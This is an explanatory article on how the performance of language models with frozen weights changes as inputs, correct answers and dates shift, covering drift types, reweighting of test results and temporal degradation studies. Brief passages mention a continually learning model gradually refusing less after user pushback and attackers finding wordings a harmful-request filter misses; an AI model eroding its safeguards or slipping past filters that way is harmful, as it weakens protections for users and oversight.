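# How a changing world affects AI models whose weights stay fixed

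## What can change when a model's weights do not?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers set by training. In nearly all commercial products, developers then leave the weights alone, and the model is called fixed, or frozen. A fixed model may stay in service for months or years. Over that time, the questions people ask it, the documents they paste into it and the facts that determine whether its answers are right all change. Its error rate can therefore rise or fall even though its weights have not changed.

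### Weights and inference

Modern language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Post-training adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters prefer.

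After release, people use the trained model, which is called inference. A person types a question, software runs it through the weights, and text comes out. Inference reads the weights but does not change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's guide to the subject, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not alter its weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces the sequence to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers update their products by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and replacing the old one. The new version is a different fixed model, even if the product keeps its name. Outsiders often cannot tell when a model has been replaced.

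### One rule, many answers

A model with fixed weights $\theta$ is a mathematical function that takes everything the model receives, $x$, and assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. Because $\theta$ doesn't change, the same $x$ always produces the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights do not change. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the answer to a prompt is "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3. If a hundred people send that prompt, about seventy will get "Yes" and thirty will get "No". One person who asks on Monday and again on Friday has a 42% chance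 of getting two different answers.

Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the output often still varies between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size can affect the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

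The tianpan.co blog post *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines engineers sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. Engineers can remove this variation by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. Few users can tell whether their provider has done so, so two different answers to the same question are weak evidence that anyone has changed the model.

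### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

Regulators need a sharper line between a model and the system around it than everyday speech draws. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to draw one in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after screening 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents. They define the model as the trained parameters (another word for weights) and the architecture that says how to compute with them. They derive three tests from the OECD's wording that parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". An element belongs to the model if the system needs it as a standing component for inference, if training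 changes it, and if it normally stays fixed afterwards. Weights pass all three tests, but a user's prompt fails because it is data that arrives at run time. The intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an answer also fail, because they vanish afterwards. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, also falls outside the model, as does retrieval, the software that fetches documents and adds them to the input.

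The distinction between a model and the system built around it has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which the developers of the application AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, reasoning that components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

Most of these components affect a fixed model by putting text into $x$. Retrieved documents do this, and so do the results of tools such as a web search or a calculator. Memory does it too, since the software stores a note in a separate database and pastes it into the input, leaving the weights unchanged. Memory is the component most likely to mislead, because a chatbot that greets a returning user by name seems to have learned something. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that an operator who finds something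 harmful in a retrieved document can delete the document, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a set of weights.

Serving software can also change a model's behaviour, because it affects the computation itself. Weights are numbers, and as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains, a separate program has to carry out the operations they encode. That program is usually easy to rewrite, but very small differences in it sometimes determine whether the model works as expected. A more careful notation is $p_{\theta,s}(y \mid x)$, where $s$ is the serving software and its settings. With $\theta$ fixed, behaviour can still change because $x$ or $s$ changes. Even if behaviour stays the same, its quality can change, because an answer that was right last year may be wrong now.

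### The parts of the world that move

Some of the movement is obvious and some of it is easy to overlook:

- Dates. The distance between the present and the training cutoff, the date after which no new data entered training, grows by a day every day. Dates also appear in the inputs themselves, in system prompts, emails and file names.
- Events. Governments fall, prices rise, courts overturn rulings. A question can keep its wording and acquire a new answer.
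- Users. The people who try a product in its first month may differ from those who use it two years later in language, expertise and patience. The same person also changes, having found out which phrasings work.
- Software. The Oxford Martin essay imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, which its developers trained in January and which has no information about programming libraries released in March.
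- Tasks. A firm that bought a model to summarise meetings may end up using it to draft contracts, without anyone having decided that this was a new use that needed new tests.
- Other AI systems. More of the text that reaches a model may come from other models, whether through web pages, through messages or through software agents that call on it directly.

Machine-learning practitioners have long called the consequences model drift, which Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines as a decline in performance over time because real-world data has changed from the training data. Its example is a fraud detector trained before the pandemic and then applied to very different shopping patterns. The term is slightly misleading for a fixed model, because the model itself has not changed. Performance can also improve. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026)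 scored two GPT-5.6 models on test items sorted by year, and performance fell over time on one benchmark and rose on another.

### The average failure rate

Software engineers faced this problem well before language models existed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses their standard definition of reliability, the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period "in a specified environment". By this definition, reliability depends on both the program and how it is used. Engineers describe that use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over inputs that shows how often each one occurs in operation. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits the idea to Musa (1993).

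Let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that the next input at time $t$ is $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on $x$. The average failure rate at time $t$ is then

$$R_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\, r(x).$$

The overall failure rate is the sum of the failure rates on each input, weighted by how often that input occurs at the time. The same sum appears in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) and in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) for models that give one response to each input, so $r(x)$ is 1 if the response is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a language model that samples its answers, $r(x)$ is the total probability that $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ puts on unacceptable outputs, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

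The weights enter this formula only through $r(x)$. The other factor, $P_t(x)$, depends on the world, so when it changes, $R_t$ can change even if the model does not.

A model's average failure rate can change when the mix of requests changes, even if its weights do not. Suppose a model handles two tasks and fails on 1% of requests for task A and 10% of requests for task B. When 90% of requests are for A, the average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. When the two tasks are equally common, it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Every ten percentage points of traffic that move from A to B add 0.9 points to the average, because the two failure rates differ by nine points. If the model failed equally often on both tasks, the mix would not affect the average.

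*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. A weighted average gives about 87% correct if 90% of the questions come from the first set, and about 73% if the sets are mixed evenly. The mixes in the evaluation were illustrative, and nobody had measured them in real use, so it shows how a change in the mix can affect reliability but not how much the mix changes in practice.

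The two-task example also simplifies real use. It assumes that task B stays the same, but any task is a mix of easier and harder requests whose proportions can shift. It also assumes that the tests covered every task. Suppose a third task, C, appears after release and makes up 5% of the traffic, while A and B keep their 90/10 split of the rest. If the model fails at C 40% of the time, the average failure rate doubles from 1.9% to 3.8%. The original tests could not have revealed this because they did not include C.

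$r(x)$ can also change. Whether an output counts as a failure depends on what is true when the user reads it, so strictly the formula should have $r_t(x)$. Both covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, and concept drift, a change in the correct answers, can affect a fixed model.

Estimating $P_t(x)$ is the hard part in practice. For a language model, the profile would have to cover intents, languages, levels of expertise, conversation histories and types of document. Deployment records are incomplete because some important groups of tasks are rare, and user feedback may be unrepresentative. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes a simple method of sorting inputs into bins, counting how many fall into each, and adding new counts to the old ones, if possible from every running copy of the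 system at once. Pooling counts across copies speeds up the estimate, but the running totals still lag behind changes in use. After a million requests split 90/10 between tasks A and B and another 100,000 split 50/50, the cumulative count puts task B at about 14% of traffic when its current share is 50%, and the estimated failure rate at 2.2% when the true rate is 5.5%.

### Models that keep learning in use

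All of this assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed. In continual learning, the model updates its weights from what it encounters while people are using it. In the Oxford Martin essay's example, a continually learning CodeBot would adjust its weights whenever programmers accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions, and after six months it would no longer be the model that evaluators had tested. If users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, such a model might gradually refuse less, without anyone having attacked it. The essay says that the frozen CodeBot's evaluation remains valid until the next version, but the weighted average supports a narrower claim. Failure rates on particular inputs carry over as long as the serving software and the right answers stay the same, and the average carries over only if the mix of inputs also stays the same.

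Companies have reasons to keep the weights frozen. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. New learning could also overwrite a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the same weights. A model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. According to the Oxford Martin essay, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models as of January 2026.

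Some current research blurs the line between fixed and changing weights. Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main model remains frozen. Whether such a system counts as fixed depends on which weights one means. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a released model keep updating its weights while the file the developer shipped stays identical, bit for bit. In a test on obscure facts, the updated model answered 78–88% of the questions that the released version could not. People who certify models often identify them by that file. If such methods reached real products, a matching file would no longer prove that the weights in use were the ones tested.

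## What kinds of distribution shift does a general-purpose language model face?

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or correct answers in a model's training or tests and those that occur in use. Researchers distinguish three main types, which are covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. The remedy depends on the type. Evaluators can sometimes correct old test results with arithmetic, but when the correct answers have changed, they need new test results. Most of the definitions come from work on classifiers, which give each input one label from a short list, such as "spam" or "not spam". These definitions fit a general-purpose language model less well.

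### Two ways to split one distribution

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that an input $x$ arrives and that $y$ is its correct answer. (Here $y$ is the right answer, whatever the model outputs.) As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, this joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The first product is how common each input is times how likely each answer is to be right for that input. The second is how common each answer is times how often each input occurs among cases with that answer. Each type of shift changes one factor and holds another fixed.

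| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | population drift, virtual concept drift |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | prior probability shift, target shift |
| Concept drift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the strict definition | concept shift, conditional shift |

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in use and found that some contradicted each other. One paper defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which most others held fixed.

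Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions also depend on the direction of causation. They use "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, such as credit card fraud, where the card user's behaviour determines whether fraud has occurred. They use "label shift" only for problems where the label determines the input, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

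For a language model, covariate shift might mean that a chatbot tested on carefully written questions starts to receive hurried messages full of slang. The right answer to each message doesn't change, but the model may handle them worse. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives unfamiliar vocabulary and style as examples of covariate shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) also treat changes in what people send to chatbots as covariate shift, and measured them in real chat logs.

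Tweets by American politicians show a shift in labels. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied the task of guessing an author's party from a single tweet. Republican tweets in their data outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, but the ratio had reversed by 2020, so $P(y)$ changed. Strict label shift would also require Republican tweets from 2020 to read like those from 2015, which is unlikely given how much the news had changed.

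Concept drift is a change in the correct output for the same input. In the survey's example, a negative word becomes slang for something positive, so a review containing it changes from a complaint to praise. Concept drift can also occur when people redefine categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes cases in which two classes merge into one, as would happen if a website combined its rules on harassment and hate speech into a single rule.

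### A filter whose flags become more reliable

Suppose an operator puts a filter in front of a language model to catch harmful requests. It flags 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

Now harmful requests rise to 5% of traffic. The filter flags 450 of the 500 harmful requests and 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones. About 49% of its flags are now correct, although it treats every individual request exactly as it did before. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

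$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

A flag always multiplies the odds of harm by 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 5 to 95 become 90 to 95.

Staff who review the flags would see an improvement, even though the number of harmful requests that get past the filter has risen from 10 to 50 in every 10,000 requests. The overall error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake, rises only from 5.05% to 5.25%, so an operator who watched only that figure would miss the increase in the mistakes that matter most.

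If this really is label shift, the operator can estimate the new share of harmful requests without reading any of them. With $\pi$ for that share and $f$ for the share of traffic that the filter flags, $f = 0.90\pi + 0.05(1 - \pi)$, and so

$$\pi = \frac{f - 0.05}{0.85}.$$

A rise in flags from 5.85% to 9.25% of traffic then means that harmful requests have risen from 1% to 5%. This calculation is valid only if the filter's two rates stay the same, which requires each class of request to look the same as before. If attackers discover a wording that the filter misses, the formula will underestimate the share of harmful requests.

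The same flag rate can have a different cause. Suppose harmful requests stay at 1% of traffic, but harmless questions about computer security become more common and the filter flags more of them by mistake. Flags could again reach 9.25% of traffic, with only about 10% of them correct instead of 49%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. To tell which has happened, someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests.

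### Reweighting old test results

Covariate shift has a remedy that reuses old tests, called importance weighting. Pollsters do something similar when they give extra weight to answers from an age group that too few people in their sample belong to. Let $Q(x)$ be the share of the tests that input $x$ makes up. The average failure rate $R_t$, which weights each input's failure rate $r(x)$ by its share of use $P_t(x)$, then becomes

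$$R_t = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P_t(x)}{Q(x)}\,r(x).$$

The fraction in the middle is the importance weight. An input that is five times as common in use as in the tests gets a weight of five.

Suppose the two-task model from earlier, which fails on 1% of A requests and 10% of B requests, was tested on 90% A requests and 10% B requests. If use is now split evenly, each A result gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each B result gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Reweighting raises the average failure rate from 1.9% to 5.5%, which is the true rate in use, without any new tests.

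Shimodaira showed that, given enough data, this ratio is the best weight for fitting a model that is too simple to match reality exactly. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used the ratio to estimate errors and proved that the weighted estimate is almost unbiased if the ratio is finite and known. They also tested it on a curve-fitting problem in which the training points clustered around 1 and the later points around 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, they used different error estimates to choose a setting for the model. The average error on the later points was 0.356 when they chose with the ordinary estimate, 0.077 with the weighted estimate, and 0.069 with full knowledge of the later points.

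Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the tests contain 900 A requests and 100 B requests, those 100 get half the weight in the reweighted estimate. Three extra failures among them, which could easily happen by chance, would raise the plain average from 1.9% to 2.2% but the reweighted one from 5.5% to 7.0%.

People rarely type the same long prompt into a language model twice, so evaluators can't count how common each prompt is. They have to group prompts or estimate the ratio between new and old frequencies some other way. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes grouping for several well-known benchmarks. MMLU, for instance, is an exam that covers many subjects but usually yields one overall score. An operator with a score for each subject and a record of how often users ask about each one could weight the scores by those frequencies. *Importance Sampling is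 All You Need* (2025) instead estimates ratios for individual prompts in programming tasks. It trains one neural network on the prompts of an old benchmark and another on those of a new benchmark, uses them to estimate how probable each old prompt is under both, and predicts a model's score on the new benchmark from the ratios of those probabilities.

Both approaches assume that the groups or estimates capture every difference that matters. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested this assumption with GPT-4.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems and two altered versions, one with changes to surface details such as the numbers and one with changes to the underlying logic. The standard adjustment, which combines importance weights with a model that predicts errors, overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both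 versions, and by more on the one with altered logic. The adjustment used numerical summaries of the text that did not capture some of what made the new problems harder.

### Inputs that no test covered

Importance weighting fails when an input never appears in the tests. Task C makes up 5% of use but none of the tests, so its weight would be 0.05 divided by zero, and there is no test result to weight. An evaluator can still reweight the results for A and B, but those results describe only the other 95% of requests.

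Statisticians call the missing condition overlap. Lin and colleagues explain it as the requirement that any text that could appear in the new setting must also have had some chance of appearing in the old one. Sugiyama and colleagues' method covers "weak" extrapolation, into regions with few samples, but does not cover extrapolation into regions with none.

Safety tests can miss serious harm when their inputs differ from those the model receives in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model could behave harmfully only on inputs that are very rare in the tests but very common in use. A clean test result therefore puts no upper limit on harm in use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about how the two sets of inputs are related.

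Kaur then compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a chatbot log. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They should differ from the log, because they were written to imitate attackers and the log records mostly ordinary use. Kaur notes that the benchmark prompts could still be close to what real attackers send, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

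### Where the categories strain

All three definitions assume that each input has a correct answer, or at least a known set of probabilities over answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that theories with exactly one label per input oversimplify, because labels contain mistakes and depend on factors missing from the input. It uses a probability distribution over labels instead. That helps with a photograph that could show either of two dog breeds, but much less with a request like "Write a toast for my sister's wedding", which has too many good answers to list.

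One way around this is to replace the correct answer with a judgement of whether an output is acceptable. Concept drift then means that the standard of acceptability has changed, as when a company bans jokes from its customer emails. Another way is to compare two models' responses to the same prompts. Seegmiller and Preum had GPT-4o compare a model trained on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts with a model that was not. This works for open-ended requests, but it shows only which response a particular judge preferred, and both responses may have been usable.

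The number of tasks a language model performs also makes shifts hard to classify. A single model may suggest diagnoses in one conversation and work out a tax bill in the next. Under the causal rule of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, diagnosis can undergo label shift and tax calculation can undergo covariate shift, so the model as a whole belongs to neither category. The classification also depends on whether one considers a single task or the whole model. During a flu epidemic, influenza is the right answer to a larger share of medical questions, which is label shift within that task. Across the whole model, the epidemic mostly means more medical questions, which is covariate shift.

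Real events also tend to change several things at once. A government budget alters tax rates and makes more people ask about tax, so $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(x)$ both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rare, and so hard "that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Later papers do allow for some combinations. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs over time and "pure covariate drift" for cases where nothing else changes. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a type of shift that includes both covariate and label shift, and notes that critics have found each assumption insufficient by itself for common tasks. Luu and colleagues, working with language data, distinguished changes in how people write from changes in the relation between texts and answers, but considered the two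 hard to disentangle and did not try to separate them.

The three types are therefore most useful for describing one task at a time. For a general-purpose model, "the distribution has shifted" is too vague to act on unless we know which task has changed and how.

### The missing date

Much concept drift occurs because the answer to a question depends on the date, but the question doesn't mention it. On 1 September 2022, the correct answer to "Who is prime minister of the United Kingdom?" was Boris Johnson. On 1 October it was Liz Truss, and on 1 November it was Rishi Sunak. This is concept drift by definition, because the input stayed the same while the correct answer changed. The correct answer to "Who was prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 October 2022?" doesn't change, because the question includes the date.

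The date $d$ is a hidden variable here, one that affects the correct answer but is absent from the input. In symbols,

$$P_t(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(y \mid x, d)\,P_t(d \mid x).$$

The first factor, the right answer for a given question and date, stays fixed. The second is the probability that someone who sends the question at time $t$ is asking about date $d$, and it shifts toward later dates as $t$ increases.

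If people had asked "Who is the UK prime minister?" at a steady rate from September through November 2022, the right answer would have been Boris Johnson for about 5% of them, Liz Truss for 54% and Rishi Sunak for 41%. A model that wasn't given the date and always gave the same name could have been right at most 54% of the time, whatever its training data contained.

The idea is old. Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote earlier definitions of drift that refer to a "changing context" and to a latent variable $t$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept drift can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference. The date is one such frame, and the country is another, since "Who is prime minister?" has different correct answers in different countries on the same day. Lin and colleagues do not discuss dates, but an unstated date fits their account of variables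 outside the text that make adjusted estimates unreliable.

An operator can supply the missing variable by putting the date in the system prompt. The input is then a question and its date, and the correct answer to that pair never changes. This removes the concept drift but introduces a new kind of input, questions with later dates. A test written in 2025 can't include a question dated 2027 with its correct answer, so the tests no longer overlap with later use, and importance weights can't correct for the lack of overlap. The date also doesn't supply facts from after the model's training cutoff, such as who won an election.

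Stating the date in a question still does more good than harm. The correct answer to a dated test question does not change, and software can detect that a question concerns a period after the training cutoff and look up the answer. An undated question gives the model and the software around it no sign that the answer has changed.

A date is not always enough, though. Two companies can have different rules about acceptable content on the same day, so a model that serves both needs information about whose rules apply.

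### Why a log of inputs cannot reveal concept drift

Many operators monitor user inputs for changes. This can detect covariate shift, but not concept drift in its strict form, which leaves $P(x)$ unchanged. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes such a case, in which the data have the same distribution before and after the change if the labels are ignored. If people ask who is prime minister equally often and in the same words the day before and the day after a handover, no statistical test on their questions can show that the answer has changed.

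Monitoring the model's outputs alone doesn't help either. If the weights and serving software stay the same, the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of outputs with the same levels of confidence, so the model keeps naming the old prime minister as before. Exposing the error requires outside information, such as a user's correction or a check of the answers against current facts.

Concept drift is often partly visible in the inputs. When a prime minister resigns, questions about the successor surge, and some users mention the news. An operator can treat such a surge as a reason to check the answers, but surges alone are an unreliable sign of drift. Questions about the prime minister also surge during an election campaign, before the office has changed hands, while a small change to a tax form can make thousands of answers wrong without increasing the number of questions about it.

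## How does a fixed model's performance change with the date of its inputs?

Researchers usually study this question by collecting dated test items, such as news articles, tweets or scientific papers, and comparing a model's scores on items from different periods. They rarely run one model year after year, and the date of the run would make no difference because the model is fixed. We can therefore use these results to predict a deployed model's future performance only if its future inputs differ from today's in roughly the way that today's differ from older ones.

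The measured effects range from a loss of more than 40 points in five years to no loss, and some scores are higher on later items.

### Predicting later text

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model gives each word of a document a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity combines these probabilities over $N$ words:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

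A model that gave each correct next word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers call the expression inside the large brackets the loss, and a rise of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a model of 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity can rise from one month to the next simply because the documents are longer, so the researchers also trained a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. On the same test documents, the first model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's for one news collection, 8% for scientific abstracts and 16% for a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test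 documents became more recent.

These percentages depend partly on the control, because a control trained on more recent text makes the same old model look more out of date. In the larger news collection, 35% of the control's training text came from the test years, against 6% in the smaller one. Lazaridou and colleagues think this explains why the larger collection showed a wider gap.

The older model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Its perplexity was about 110 on words that were new or had become much more common since its training, compared with 22 on all words. The first time such a word appeared in a document, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still within the text available to the model, and 2,719 if it was not. A fixed model can therefore predict a new word much better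 when an earlier appearance is still in the available text.

Increasing the number of parameters by 60% lowered perplexity throughout, but the larger model fell behind at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model, trained on newer data, predicted text better than the larger one.

Whether higher perplexity leads to wrong answers depends on what the input contains. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models 438 questions about who held a political office on a given date in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended longer before 2019. They also gave models news articles from 2009 and asked 10,000 questions about the articles. Models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing material. The training texts ended only one year apart, so the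 second test does not rule out a slower decline in reading comprehension.

### Large losses on some tasks and almost none on others

Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-2, an early language model, on labelled examples from each period. They then tested each version on the other periods. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for guessing an American politician's party from a tweet:

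| Labelled tweets used for fine-tuning | Score on 2015 tweets | Score on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| From 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

Each row shows how one fixed model scores on tweets from different years. The 2015 version scored 91.4 on 2015 tweets and 43 points lower on 2020 tweets. But even the version trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on them, which suggests that the task itself had become harder. Luu and colleagues therefore compare down the columns, where each version is tested on the same tweets. On 2020 tweets, using old training examples lowered the score by 29.6 points.

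Newer training data did not help with older text. The 2020 version did worse on 2015 tweets than the 2015 version did on 2020 tweets. This matters to anyone who uses a recent model on archived text.

To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues defined a temporal degradation score. Let $S_{t' \to t}$ be the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$. They compute

$$D(t' \to t) = -(S_{t' \to t} - S_{t \to t}) \times \mathrm{sign}(t' - t),$$

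where the sign is $-1$ if the training data is older than the test data and $+1$ if it is newer. Without the sign, a graph of losses against training date would be V-shaped, because training too early and training too late both hurt. The sign turns the V into a single rising line, whose slope is the degradation score for that test period. The score for the task is the average slope over all test periods. Suppose a model trained one year too early loses 8 points and a model trained one year too late loses 10. The values of $D$ are then −8, 0 and 10, and the slope is 9 points per year.

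The party task had the highest score, 7.72. Identifying which of three news outlets had published an article came next at 5.46, and summarising news scored 1.38. Deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, an organisation or a place scored only 0.96, although the party task used Twitter too. Predicting the star rating of a restaurant review scored 0.26, and a version fine-tuned on the oldest reviews did almost equally well on reviews from 2014 (58.6) and 2019 (58.3). The scores depend somewhat on how researchers divide the years into periods, so small differences between tasks mean little.

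Part of the loss on the party task probably came from label shift, since the balance of Republican and Democratic tweets reversed over the period. Label shift can't explain the loss on the news outlet task, because Luu and colleagues kept the three outlets equally common in every period. A version fine-tuned on articles from 2009–2010 scored 94.1 on articles from those years but 52.4 on articles from 2015–2016.

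### Newer text without newer labels

If a model's performance fell only because language had changed, developers could fix it by pretraining on recent text. Such text needs no labels, so it is nearly free, whereas labelled examples are expensive.

Training on recent text improves a model's predictions of new text. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained on tweets up to 2019 and updated it every quarter with 4.2 million new ones, keeping a frozen copy each time. Because these models fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word, the researchers measured pseudo-perplexity. They hid each token in turn and scored how well the model recovered it from the words on both sides. The copy frozen after the first quarter of 2020 did 13.68% worse on tweets from the last quarter of 2021 than on tweets from its own quarter. Over one year, the four copies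 from 2020 got between 7.5% and 11.4% worse.

For example, to fill the blank in "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", the copy from the first quarter of 2020 ranked "bag" highest, while the next two ranked "mask" highest. By the end of 2020 the top answer was "bag" again.

Later copies had also trained on more tweets, which could have improved them regardless of the tweets' dates. To check this, Loureiro and colleagues trained one copy on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021. The extra tweets lowered pseudo-perplexity on fourth-quarter tweets from 4.565 to 4.534, while adding the same number of fourth-quarter tweets instead lowered it to 4.463. In this comparison, the date of the tweets accounted for about 70% of the improvement from adding fourth-quarter tweets.

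Learning to predict tweets better only slightly improved GPT-2's ability to classify them by party. When Luu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 further on 2020 tweets before fine-tuning it on 2015 labels, its classification score on 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Fine-tuning on 2020 labels gave 78.0. A plausible reason is that recent tweets contain the new names and topics but not the party that goes with them.

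Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media*, found the same in a broader test with ten models and five Twitter tasks. They fine-tuned each model once on labelled tweets from before the test period, and once on an equally large sample that included some from the test period. With only the older labels, the models scored an average of 4.5 points lower in detecting hate speech, 2.4 lower in recognising names and 1.7 lower in working out what a name referred to. The average loss was under one point for classifying topics and sentiment.

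Pretraining on text from the test period did not seem to solve the problem, because models that had such text gained about as much from labels of the same period as models that did not. On name recognition, the labels improved scores by 3.5% for models with the text and 3.8% for models without it. The two groups also gained about equally in working out what names referred to.

One task in Luu and colleagues' study is an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on papers from 2009–2011 to tell which of two AI conferences had published a paper. With extra pretraining on scientific text from 2018–2020, its score on papers from those years rose from 72.0 to 86.0. Newer text can evidently be enough for some tasks, but developers can't rely on it.

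Hate speech detection showed the largest performance loss in Ushio and Camacho-Collados' study, even though the labelled tweets for fine-tuning ended on 3 March 2015 and the test tweets dated from 4 to 14 March. The share of hateful tweets also differed between the two sets of labels, and equalising it reduced the average benefit of newer labels from 5.2% to 3.1%. The subject of conversation also changed within days, and some of the tweets that the models classified correctly only with newer labels were about contestants on the television show *My Kitchen Rules*.

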